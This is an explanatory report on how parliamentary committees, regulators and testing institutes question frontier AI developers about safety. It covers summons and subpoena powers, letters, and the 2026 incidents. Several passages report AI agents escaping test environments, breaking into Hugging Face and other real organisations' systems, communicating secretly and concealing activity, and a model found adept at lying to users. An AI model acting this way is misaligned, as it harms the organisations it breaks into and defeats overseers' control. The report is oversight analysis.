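# How parliamentary committees and government agencies scrutinise the safety practices of private AI developers

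## Who can question AI companies about safety, and why it matters

Legislatures and government agencies scrutinise AI safety to find out whether the companies building the most capable AI systems understand and control the dangers of those systems. They focus mainly on frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Scrutiny can range from a question in a committee room to a month of technical tests on an unreleased model. Most of the arrangements for it are only a few years old.

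Two kinds of danger come up most often. One is misuse, where a person gets a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is that AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, do things nobody asked for. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, cautions that researchers still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. That disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle because the companies hold much of the evidence.

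### What the companies know

A developer's staff test a new model during training and again before release. They check whether it can find security flaws in software, and whether it gives dangerous help in biology or deceives people. The results can determine whether the model is released. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had launched earlier that month, after internal testing found it adept at lying to users. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Fladgate. OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to tell the public.

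Developers use their newest models in-house to write code and do research, sometimes before release, a practice known as internal deployment. In late November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about where this was heading. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes the passage he read to MPs: "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". A rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale does not cover this stage.

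Companies also keep logs of what their agents did, including when they misbehaved. Fladgate relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. These incidents range from bypassing a filter to breaking out of a test environment, so the total is a poor guide to severity, and only someone with the logs could tell which were serious. The public can also learn of a serious case months later. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, but Australians did not hear of it until their prime minister told them on 23 September.

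A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. How well a company guards that file matters to every government, but a company that published its defences in detail would help thieves. Because there is a legitimate reason for this secrecy, it is harder for outsiders to tell when a company is using security as an excuse to withhold information.

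### Safety frameworks and the reports that accompany models

Frontier developers publish a good deal about safety. The central document is usually a safety framework, a company's own rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. They work in broadly the same way. The company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It then tests new models against that threshold. The company commits to adding stronger safeguards if a model reaches it, or to holding the model back until they are in place.

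When developers release a model, they normally publish a second document, the system card or model card, describing the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they chose. Outside testers sometimes contribute findings, but the company's employees write the card and choose what goes into it, just as they write the framework.

British MPs heard about a weakness in this arrangement in the autumn of 2026. Developers told them that they would not release unsafe models, but Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say that their models passed, even if they applied different thresholds.

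The companies' position has some merit. Their engineers know the models better than any official does, and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is evidence that internal rules can stop a commercial release. But Fladgate describes that decision as rare, and one cancelled launch doesn't show how many released models a stricter or more independent judge would have held back.

### The incidents of summer 2026

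On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, reported that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. The agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and Rough adds that they took steps to conceal their activity. According to Rough, the UK government responded to the summer's incidents by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability", which the trade publication Computer Weekly likened to first responders for cyberattacks.

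Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a security evaluation and gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, a different one each time. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

Both companies came forward publicly, and quickly by the standards of the Medicare case, but outsiders received only the companies' own accounts. Twenty-three members of the US House of Representatives complained in a 10 August letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had not yet released the relevant logs. In September, Google and Meta also confirmed that agents had broken containment, and OpenAI reported further incidents involving US federal agencies.

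The break-ins changed the argument about scrutiny because a sceptical legislator could no longer treat loss of control over an AI system as only a forecast. There were now named victims, and somebody had to be able to ask factual questions about what had happened.

### Four kinds of public body

Whether a body can question AI companies about safety depends on its powers. Four kinds of body do most of the questioning, and they have different strengths.

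Legislative committees question people and publish what they learn. In the UK the main ones are select committees, cross-party groups of MPs that each examine a government department or subject. Their strength is that they can put one witness's evidence to another in public. On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns. It then immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials last. This order, which the committee describes in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), made it hard for the companies to avoid questions they disliked. A committee can make recommendations and embarrass a developer, but it cannot fine one or take a model off the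 market.

Regulators demand information and penalise companies that withhold it or break the rules. The EU's regulator for the most capable models is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can use its general powers on AI companies. The UK has no regulator for frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, but Rough found in October 2026 that the government had introduced no such legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

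In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the British government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI judged it a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, replied for the government that AI should be regulated at the point of use, and pointed to laws covering particular sectors. That policy makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it fits poorly with a danger that arises inside the developer's company before there is any use to regulate.

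Technical institutes test models. AISI, the first state body of its kind, tests them before and after release, and had tested over 30 by April 2026, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*. Its staff can find out by experiment what a committee could only ask about, but they depend on developers inviting them to test. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. AISI could not legally require Anthropic to submit it.

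The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses it, introduced it as the "primary point of contact" for companies on testing, which suggests support more than inspection. After President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Its chain of command may also be changing, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of its senior officials will answer to two White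 House officials.

Prosecutors and attorneys general can investigate and sue AI companies. Each US state has an attorney general, its chief law officer, who can enforce existing consumer protection or public safety laws without a new AI statute. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that a hearing would not have obtained. Lawsuits are slow, however, and generally begin after something has gone wrong.

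Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. The FTC, for example, both regulates and sues companies. A few American states have also assigned an office to receive safety and incident reports from developers. Such an office mainly collects information, and any investigating is secondary. The table sets out the legal position of the main bodies.

| Body | Legal basis | Can it compel? | Answers to |
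|---|---|---|---|
| UK select committees | House of Commons standing orders, chiefly No. 152 for departmental committees | Yes, by summons to people within the UK | The House of Commons |
| AISI (UK) | No statute; a government unit under the Cabinet Office | No; developers grant access voluntarily | Ministers, and through them Parliament |
| US congressional committees | The legislative power in the US Constitution; House and Senate rules | Yes, by subpoena | The House or the Senate |
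| CAISI (US) | A decision of the Commerce Department, within NIST | No; it tests under agreements with developers | The Commerce Secretary, with a growing White House role |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, by demands for documents and testimony that courts can enforce | Congress, which oversees and funds it, and the President, who appoints its members |
| State attorneys general (US) | State constitutions and state laws, especially on consumer protection | Yes, by subpoena or similar demand, and through lawsuits | Voters, in most states |
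| State AI-reporting offices (US) | State AI laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Partly; developers must file the reports that the law lists | The state's governor and legislature |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Yes, by request for information, with fines for non-compliance | The European Commission; EU courts can review decisions |
| European Parliament committees | EU treaties and the Parliament's rules of procedure | No; company witnesses come by invitation | The full European Parliament |

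In Britain, AISI has technical expertise but no power to compel answers from AI companies, while MPs have that power but few technical staff. *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, proposes keeping that division and adding a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training or block a release. Ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the evidence. The committee also acknowledged that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, which no domestic reform can change.

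Other countries have gaps too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, compares 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well at setting up institutions, but fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The comparison measures what governments have announced or enacted, so a country whose reporting scheme exists mostly on paper could easily score too well.

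### Who holds the AI brief in the UK

The departments involved in British scrutiny of AI changed in July 2026. Until then, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023, was responsible for AI. Burnham abolished it on taking office. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and also gained a new AI Taskforce. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, became Minister for AI. He attends Cabinet, and his post is split between the Cabinet Office and BIST.

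Select committees shadow departments, so the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee lost the basis for its remit when DSIT ended. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, had written to Narayan on 4 September about the Hugging Face incident. In the letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked, among other things, what reporting requirements existed for such events. Within weeks the committee had become the Science and Technology Committee. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explains that the committee's official remit now covers only the Government Office for Science, a small advisory body.

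The lead passed to the BIST Committee under Liam Byrne, which opened its long-term AI inquiry with the October hearing. Its remit is an awkward fit, because the House of Commons appointed it to examine BIST and its associated public bodies, whereas AISI and AI strategy sit in the Cabinet Office. This has not yet stopped the MPs from asking questions, since Narayan's double post gives them a minister to call and AISI did appear in October. Other committees have an interest too. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for AISI to be given a statutory basis and for an independent AI oversight body.

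Opinions of the reorganisation were mostly poor. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had regarded DSIT as "a department that made sense". Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* quotes the former government AI adviser Matt Clifford, who called DSIT's abolition "a big mistake". It also reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. Such departures could weaken scrutiny, because AISI cannot compel anyone and relies on having staff whom companies consider worth letting in.

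However, AISI now sits much closer to the Prime Minister. On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the select committees, and read from the institute's letter. In it, the institute warned that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them, but said it was highly uncertain. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. He also announced a new Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, less than three months after abolishing the one that covered digital policy and technology.

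## The power of committees to summon witnesses and demand papers

Legislative committees get most of their evidence by asking for it. A chair writes to a company, and the company sends a representative without any mention of compulsion. The power to compel matters when a company refuses, but it also matters when a company is deciding how to answer an invitation, because it will ask its lawyers what happens if it declines. The answer depends heavily on which legislature sent the invitation.

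### From invitation to admonishment in the House of Commons

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records". According to the Institute for Government, departmental committees can use it to compel anyone in the UK except ministers, MPs and peers to attend and answer questions. They normally start with an informal request. If the witness refuses, the committee can agree a formal order, or summons, naming a date and time. According to a Commons guide reproduced in whitehall1212's *The Commons power to summon witnesses* (2011), the chair signs the order and either posts it or has it delivered by hand by the office of the Serjeant at Arms, who is responsible for order in the Commons. Committees can demand documents in the same way.

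Press reports often call an invitation a summons. In September 2026 LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" the four companies. The committee's own announcement, UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), describes letters of invitation. All four companies accepted, so the committee did not have to respond to a refusal. Two other committees did in early 2025, when Google and OpenAI turned down a joint session on AI and copyright because a government consultation on the subject was still open. According to Broadcast's *Select committee chair seeks answers from Google and OpenAI*, Chi Onwurah responded by sending four written questions and asking the companies to attend any future session.

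A committee cannot punish someone who ignores its summons. It has to ask the whole House to order the witness to attend. If the witness still refuses, the House can refer the case to the Committee of Privileges, which investigates alleged contempts, and then vote on its findings.

Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum, went through all of these stages. Evans (2021), a former Commons clerk, describes the case in *Will they come when you do call for them?* Cummings refused to give evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's inquiry into "fake news", then defied an order from the House, the first of its kind in nearly a century. The House referred him in June 2018 to the Committee of Privileges, which found him in contempt in March 2019. On 2 April MPs voted to admonish him, which is a formal reprimand. Less than four months later he became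 the Prime Minister's chief political adviser.

In theory, the House of Commons can still fine and imprison people. The Clerk of the House, John Benger, and his colleague Mark Hutton discussed these powers in their evidence in the Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019). The House had not fined anyone since about 1660 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. Hutton doubted that the police would carry out an arrest warrant from the Speaker today, because they would feel bound by the same law that governs their other work, including human rights law. Benger thought the word "summons" was misleading, because in practice it meant that MPs would publish a criticism of anyone who stayed away.

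Even so, summonses usually work. Benger counted only one between 1992 and 2007 and 11 or 12 from then until 2019, when about 3,000 witnesses were appearing in each parliamentary session. Hutton said that almost everyone summoned had turned up, partly because people in public life want to protect their reputations. Rupert and James Murdoch appeared in 2011 after an official delivered a summons in person, according to the New Statesman. A frontier developer that wants government contracts, or a say in future regulation, has similar reasons to cooperate. Jones and Ludlam, in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, advise companies that attending is generally better, since a competent appearance often avoids the headlines that a refusal would bring.

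However, the small number of summonses does not prove that invitations are enough. In *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*, Evans admits that he and his colleagues strongly discouraged committees from using the power. They feared that one open act of defiance would destroy a "carefully cultivated illusion of omnipotence" for every committee. He also says that some witnesses ask for a summons so that they can show they had no choice about handing over particular evidence. A summons could therefore help an AI company's employee who is willing to talk but has signed a confidentiality agreement.

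Lying to a committee carries little more risk than refusing to attend. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, but committees rarely put witnesses on oath, and Evans reports that nobody has ever been prosecuted. In October 2016, the House admonished two witnesses from the newspaper publisher News International for misleading MPs during a 2009–10 inquiry that touched on phone hacking.

### Mark Zuckerberg and the Facebook papers

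A committee can summon a witness of any nationality, but it cannot compel one who stays abroad. In 2018 the committee that pursued Cummings also asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to give evidence. He repeatedly declined and sent other executives. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, warned that he would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered the country. On 27 November 2018 the committee met jointly with parliamentarians from eight other countries. A Facebook vice-president answered their questions, and a chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it stood empty. The committee later wrote that Zuckerberg had shown contempt for Parliament, but the House took no action against him.

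That same month, the committee got hold of Facebook's internal documents by another route. Six4Three, a small American app developer, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained company emails through the lawsuit, but the court had sealed them. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London on business, Collins sent an official to his hotel with an order to produce the papers. Kramer missed the deadline, and officials escorted him to Parliament, where they told him he risked a fine or prison. He handed the papers over. The committee published about 250 pages of them on 5 December, over Facebook's objections. Parliamentary privilege protected it from legal action in Britain for doing so.

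Kramer gave in to a threat that the House's senior clerks, a few months later, considered close to unenforceable. He was alone in a foreign city, whereas Zuckerberg had lawyers and could stay at home. The episode also exposed Kramer to trouble with the California court, so this is a harsh method to use on someone who is not the target of the inquiry.

The territorial rule affects frontier developers unevenly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so MPs could serve a summons on its leaders there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta make their main decisions in California. A committee could summon their British staff, but a policy manager in London may not know why engineers in San Francisco changed a safety test. A former employee who passed through London with relevant documents would be in much the same position as Kramer.

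### The failed attempt to make refusal a crime

The Committee of Privileges spent years examining this weakness. In May 2021, after considering whether to leave things alone or reassert the House's old powers, it chose to propose a law. Its draft bill would make it a criminal offence to disobey a select committee's summons. UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022) explains how the committee then revised the bill. The Speaker would issue the summons, the courts would try anyone who ignored it without a reasonable excuse, and the maximum prison sentence would be cut from two years to six months. Giving MPs an unsatisfactory answer would not be an offence.

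Critics objected to involving the courts. Evans cites the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg, who did not want juries deciding whether a committee's purpose gave a witness a reasonable excuse to stay away, since that is a political question. The barrister Alex Horne thought committees would do better to spend their time on ministers and government agencies. People also disagreed about whether the problem was big enough to need a law. In the session transcribed in UKPOL's *Jacob Rees-Mogg* (2021), the then Leader of the House asked how many summoned witnesses attended, so that MPs would not legislate based on a few famous cases. The committee's chair replied that the vast majority came without difficulty, and that the hard cases were the problem.

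Evans answers the worry about the courts by pointing to Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. All six have laws on defying their parliaments, and he found no serious conflict between courts and legislators in any of them. He also found no case of anyone using the penalties. He reads this as a sign that they may deter people, but concedes that it could equally mean they are redundant. Australia's maximum fine for a corporation was A$25,000 when he wrote, and Ireland's was €500,000. Such fines would hardly trouble a large AI company, though a named executive would probably worry more about a criminal record.

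The bill made no progress. In the House of Commons' *Committee of Privileges* (2022), Bernard Jenkin presented the report to MPs and said he suspected that the government would struggle to find time for the bill. He also argued that select committees exist to scrutinise the public sector and should not regulate private companies, a narrower view of their role than the one behind the present AI inquiry. The government replied to the report in October 2022, and UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019) records that the contempts inquiry closed on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for an election. Jones and Ludlam note that Labour has not taken up the proposals since.

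Even if the bill had passed, it would have done little to make an executive in California give evidence. Public inquiries set up under the Inquiries Act 2005 already have the kind of power the committee wanted, and people who refuse to comply can be fined or imprisoned. In 2024 the inquiry into the Post Office scandal wanted oral evidence from Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer. She lived in Australia and declined, and the inquiry's chair concluded that he had no adequate means of making her attend.

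### Invitations from the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) cannot summon a company. Ordinary committees can only invite companies to appear. The Parliament can also set up temporary committees of inquiry, but these cannot force a private company to testify either, and the EU treaties confine them to alleged breaches or maladministration in applying EU law. MEPs have sought stronger powers for more than a decade, but the national governments and the Commission, whose consent is required, have not agreed.

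A company that accepts an invitation can therefore bargain over the terms. Zuckerberg met the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups in May 2018 for roughly an hour and a half. They asked all their questions first, and he chose which ones to answer at the end. Several MEPs complained afterwards that he had skipped their questions.

The European Parliament's one real sanction is to withdraw the passes that let a company's lobbyists enter its buildings. It first did this in 2017 to Monsanto, which had refused to attend a hearing about its weedkiller glyphosate. In February 2024 it did the same to Amazon, which had declined to discuss working conditions in its warehouses. Losing a pass is embarrassing and makes lobbying less convenient, though lobbyists can still meet MEPs elsewhere. The sanction doesn't produce testimony, and MEPs held the glyphosate hearing without Monsanto.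 It would hurt an AI developer most while the Parliament was amending a law that affected the developer's business.

### How Congress enforces a subpoena

The US Congress has much stronger powers. House rules let committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas, either by a majority vote or through the chair if the committee has delegated that authority. Senate committees can also issue subpoenas, under rules that each committee writes. Because the majority party holds the chairs and most of the seats, it normally decides who receives a subpoena.

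If a witness refuses to comply, Congress can bring three kinds of contempt proceedings. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey and Dolan, 2012) distinguishes them by purpose.

Criminal contempt punishes a witness for refusing to comply. The committee votes to recommend it, the full House or Senate votes to approve it, and the presiding officer sends the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington. PolicyRisk's *Congressional Investigations & Contempt of Congress* gives the maximum penalty as a year in jail and a fine. Two former advisers to President Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in 2024 for defying the committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. But the prosecutor works for the Justice Department, which has declined to bring many such cases, and a conviction doesn't get Congress the documents it wanted.

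Civil enforcement is better suited to obtaining documents. Congress asks a federal judge to order compliance, and a witness who still refuses is then defying a court. The Senate has had a statute for this since 1978, and its own lawyers bring the case, so it does not need the Justice Department. In 2016 it used the statute against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, who had defied a subpoena for documents on how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue, a judge ordered Ferrer to comply that August, and the investigators published their findings from the documents in January 2017. A committee would want similar records from a frontier AI developer, showing how it applied its own safety rules. But civil enforcement can be slow, as nearly ten months passed between the Senate's vote on Backpage and the investigators'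 report.

Inherent contempt is the oldest of the three and is meant to make a witness comply. The House or Senate sends its own officer to arrest the witness and holds the trial itself. Garvey (2019), in *Congressional Subpoenas*, calls this power "long-dormant", and neither chamber has detained anyone under it since the 1930s.

Congress also has better protection against lies than Westminster does. The Congressional Research Service (2007) lists false statements, perjury and obstruction among the crimes a witness may commit by misleading Congress. Perjury requires an oath but the false-statements law does not, so an executive who knowingly misleads a congressional investigation risks prosecution even when not under oath.

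### What a subpoena may be used for

The US Constitution does not mention congressional subpoenas, but the courts allow them because Congress needs information to legislate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's arrest of an Ohio banker who had ignored its subpoenas. The Senate was investigating his brother, a former attorney general, and the Court presumed that the Senate wanted the facts for possible legislation.

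Thirty years later, in *Watkins v. United States*, the Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to tell a House committee about people he believed had left the Communist Party. The committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry, and the Court said Congress had no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), which concerned subpoenas to the president's accountants and banks, the Court set a stricter test for a sitting president's personal papers. It also repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas to enforce the law, which is a job for prosecutors and courts.

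An AI company does not have a president's protection against subpoenas, so a well-drafted subpoena about model safety should easily survive a legal challenge. To decide whether the law should require stronger containment, a committee could ask how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Its legal position would be weaker if its stated aim were to prove that a particular executive had committed a crime.

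Some local legislatures can also issue subpoenas. New York City's charter lets city council committees take testimony under oath and demand documents, provided the investigation relates to the city's affairs or the council's own powers. A committee could reasonably ask about an AI system that city agencies use, but it would have a harder time justifying a general inquiry into how a company trains its models. If a company refused to comply, the council would have to go to a New York court, whose power to compel witnesses generally stops at the state line. The council could serve a subpoena at a developer's New York office, but that may not be enough to bring the chief executive from San Francisco, and the company could contest a demand for records held in California.

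### The August 2026 letter to the Speaker

On 10 August 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, 19 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for immediate public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to learn what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. The question about regulation would have given any subpoena a sound legislative purpose.

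They had to ask because members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, called the meeting very productive and spoken of a light-touch framework. Nothing published on the day of the letter suggested that it had changed his mind. Greg Casar, who led the effort, also wrote directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) later called OpenAI's reply insufficient.

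The Speaker could have pressed his committee chairs, but a hearing with reluctant witnesses would still have needed several separate decisions. The table compares those decisions with the position in the Senate, where Democrats take control in January 2027.

| Step | Who must agree | House, August 2026 | Senate, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | The committee's chair, or a majority of its members if the chair refuses | Republican chairs | Democratic chairs |
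| Issue a subpoena | A majority of the committee, or the chair where the rules allow | Republican majorities | Democratic majorities, under each committee's rules |
| Find a witness in contempt | The committee, then the full chamber | Republican majority | Democratic majority, though ending debate can take 60 of 100 votes |
| Enforce by prosecution | The Justice Department | Trump administration | Trump administration |
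| Enforce by lawsuit | The full chamber, then a federal judge | Republican majority; no specific statute | Democratic majority, with the 1978 statute; same 60-vote hurdle |

The minority has one way to obtain a subpoena without the chair's agreement. When a committee is meeting, any member may be able to propose a subpoena, and a few votes from the majority party can carry it. In July 2025 Summer Lee, who later signed the August letter, proposed that a House subcommittee subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans joined the Democrats and the motion passed 8–2. A similar motion on AI would have needed a suitable meeting and Republicans willing to break with their leaders.

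The change in the Senate will give Democrats the first two steps in the table. Those are enough for most companies, because few will fight a subpoena all the way to a contempt vote. The 60-vote hurdle would help a company that did, since Democrats would probably need Republican help to get past it. Casar and his co-signatories would gain nothing directly, because House members have no vote in Senate committees.

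### The Nvidia inquiry

The Senate Banking Committee's requests to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, show how much a witness's response can depend on who is asking. In June 2026 the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, invited Huang to testify. Bell reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines invitation to testify* that Huang said he was "unable to attend" and offered senators a visit to Nvidia's headquarters instead. In November the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, asked Huang to appear voluntarily on 3 December. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen’s testimony* (2026), Scott said the committee was prepared to use subpoenas if Huang stayed away. Huang came, and senators from both parties questioned him for more than three hours.

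Scott's threat was probably not the only reason Huang testified. Between the two invitations, Nvidia had become the centre of a scandal over whether a customer in Singapore had diverted its advanced chips to China, and Huang had resigned and then returned to his post. The Justice Department had also sent the company subpoenas, according to a source cited in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Refusing in December would have looked much worse than it had in June.

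The committee did not have to subpoena Huang, but at the end of his hearing it voted to authorise a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export rules. Lutnick had already promised to attend a public hearing on 17 December, after days of dispute over the date and format. According to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*, the motion, from the Republican Thom Tillis, allows Scott to issue the subpoena only if Lutnick fails to appear. It passed by voice vote, and Daily Sabah reports that nobody audibly objected.

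This inquiry concerns chip exports. It has not examined how developers test their models or contain their agents, and Scott based his demand on the committee's jurisdiction over export controls. Warren is on track to chair the committee from January, but she would likewise have to tie any demand for OpenAI's incident logs to its remit. The Senate's Commerce Committee, which covers science and technology, could justify such a demand more easily. So could the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which has an unusually broad remit and issued the Backpage subpoena.

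## Letters and written questions from legislators

Any legislator can write a letter, whereas a subpoena usually needs a majority. For technical subjects, a letter also has advantages over a hearing. A witness at a hearing can say that they don't have a figure to hand, and the questioner's time soon runs out, but a company that receives the question in writing has weeks to get the figure from its engineers. Legislators can ask for exact dates and numbers, put the same questions to several companies and compare the answers.

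Letters also give the company advantages. Its lawyers can draft the reply and leave out anything awkward, and nobody can interrupt with a follow-up question. It can also ignore the letter, unless the sender can obtain a subpoena. Some legislators prefer to ask for a briefing, as members of both parties on a House subcommittee did in a letter to OpenAI on 31 July 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Company staff may speak more freely in private, but the public cannot check their answers.

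### The House Democrats' questions to OpenAI

Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI on 10 August. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reported 29 signatories. The letter, which Representative Casar's office (2026) published, contains 23 numbered questions, many with several parts. The members also asked OpenAI to publicly release its logs of the Hugging Face incident, and set a deadline of 24 August.

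The members said that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated high risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework prescribed. OpenAI had justified this by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to carry on a long task unaided. The members asked how the company would comply with the framework now that its models had clearly shown this ability.

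OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later that the response was insufficient. The company had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports from Hugging Face and the software firm JFrog, and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research organisations. It also told him that its engineers were building an automated way to shut down misbehaving systems, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already described this work publicly. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had provided some of the logs, but Casar's letter and The Next Web both contradict this.

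The table takes six of the original questions, slightly shortened, and sets them against Casar's list of what remained unanswered.

| Question to OpenAI | What could confirm the answer | What OpenAI had provided by 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agent get access to the internet? | Network logs | A date, 26 May, in published accounts |
| How did OpenAI classify the models under its Preparedness Framework, on what date, and who decided? | Internal records of the decision | No answer |
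| How many times in the past year did an internally deployed model act outside its authorised boundary? | Incident logs, if OpenAI noticed and recorded each case | No count |
| Has OpenAI shared information about the incident with law enforcement or government agencies? | The agencies' own records | No agency named |
| Does OpenAI believe it has found every unauthorised action by these models, and on what basis? | Only the search methods, since nobody can inspect a belief | No answer |
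| Does OpenAI commit to guardrails that guarantee no repeat? | Nothing, until another incident happens | No answer |

The first four questions ask for facts that an investigator with access to the records could check. A low incident count, however, could mean either well-behaved models or poor monitoring. The public figure of tens of thousands of incidents came from an Axios report, and neither company had given it to Casar.

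The last two questions invited reassurance, but OpenAI offered none, perhaps wisely. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes OpenAI's later disclosure that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A confident answer in August that it had found everything could have proved wrong. The useful part of the fifth question was its request for the basis of OpenAI's belief, which outsiders could use to judge whether the search was thorough.

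OpenAI had some reason to hold back the logs, because raw records of a break-in can contain passwords and details of flaws that others could exploit. The members also asked for public release, which was easier to refuse than a confidential handover would have been. Neither point explains why the company could not say who had classified its models, or when.

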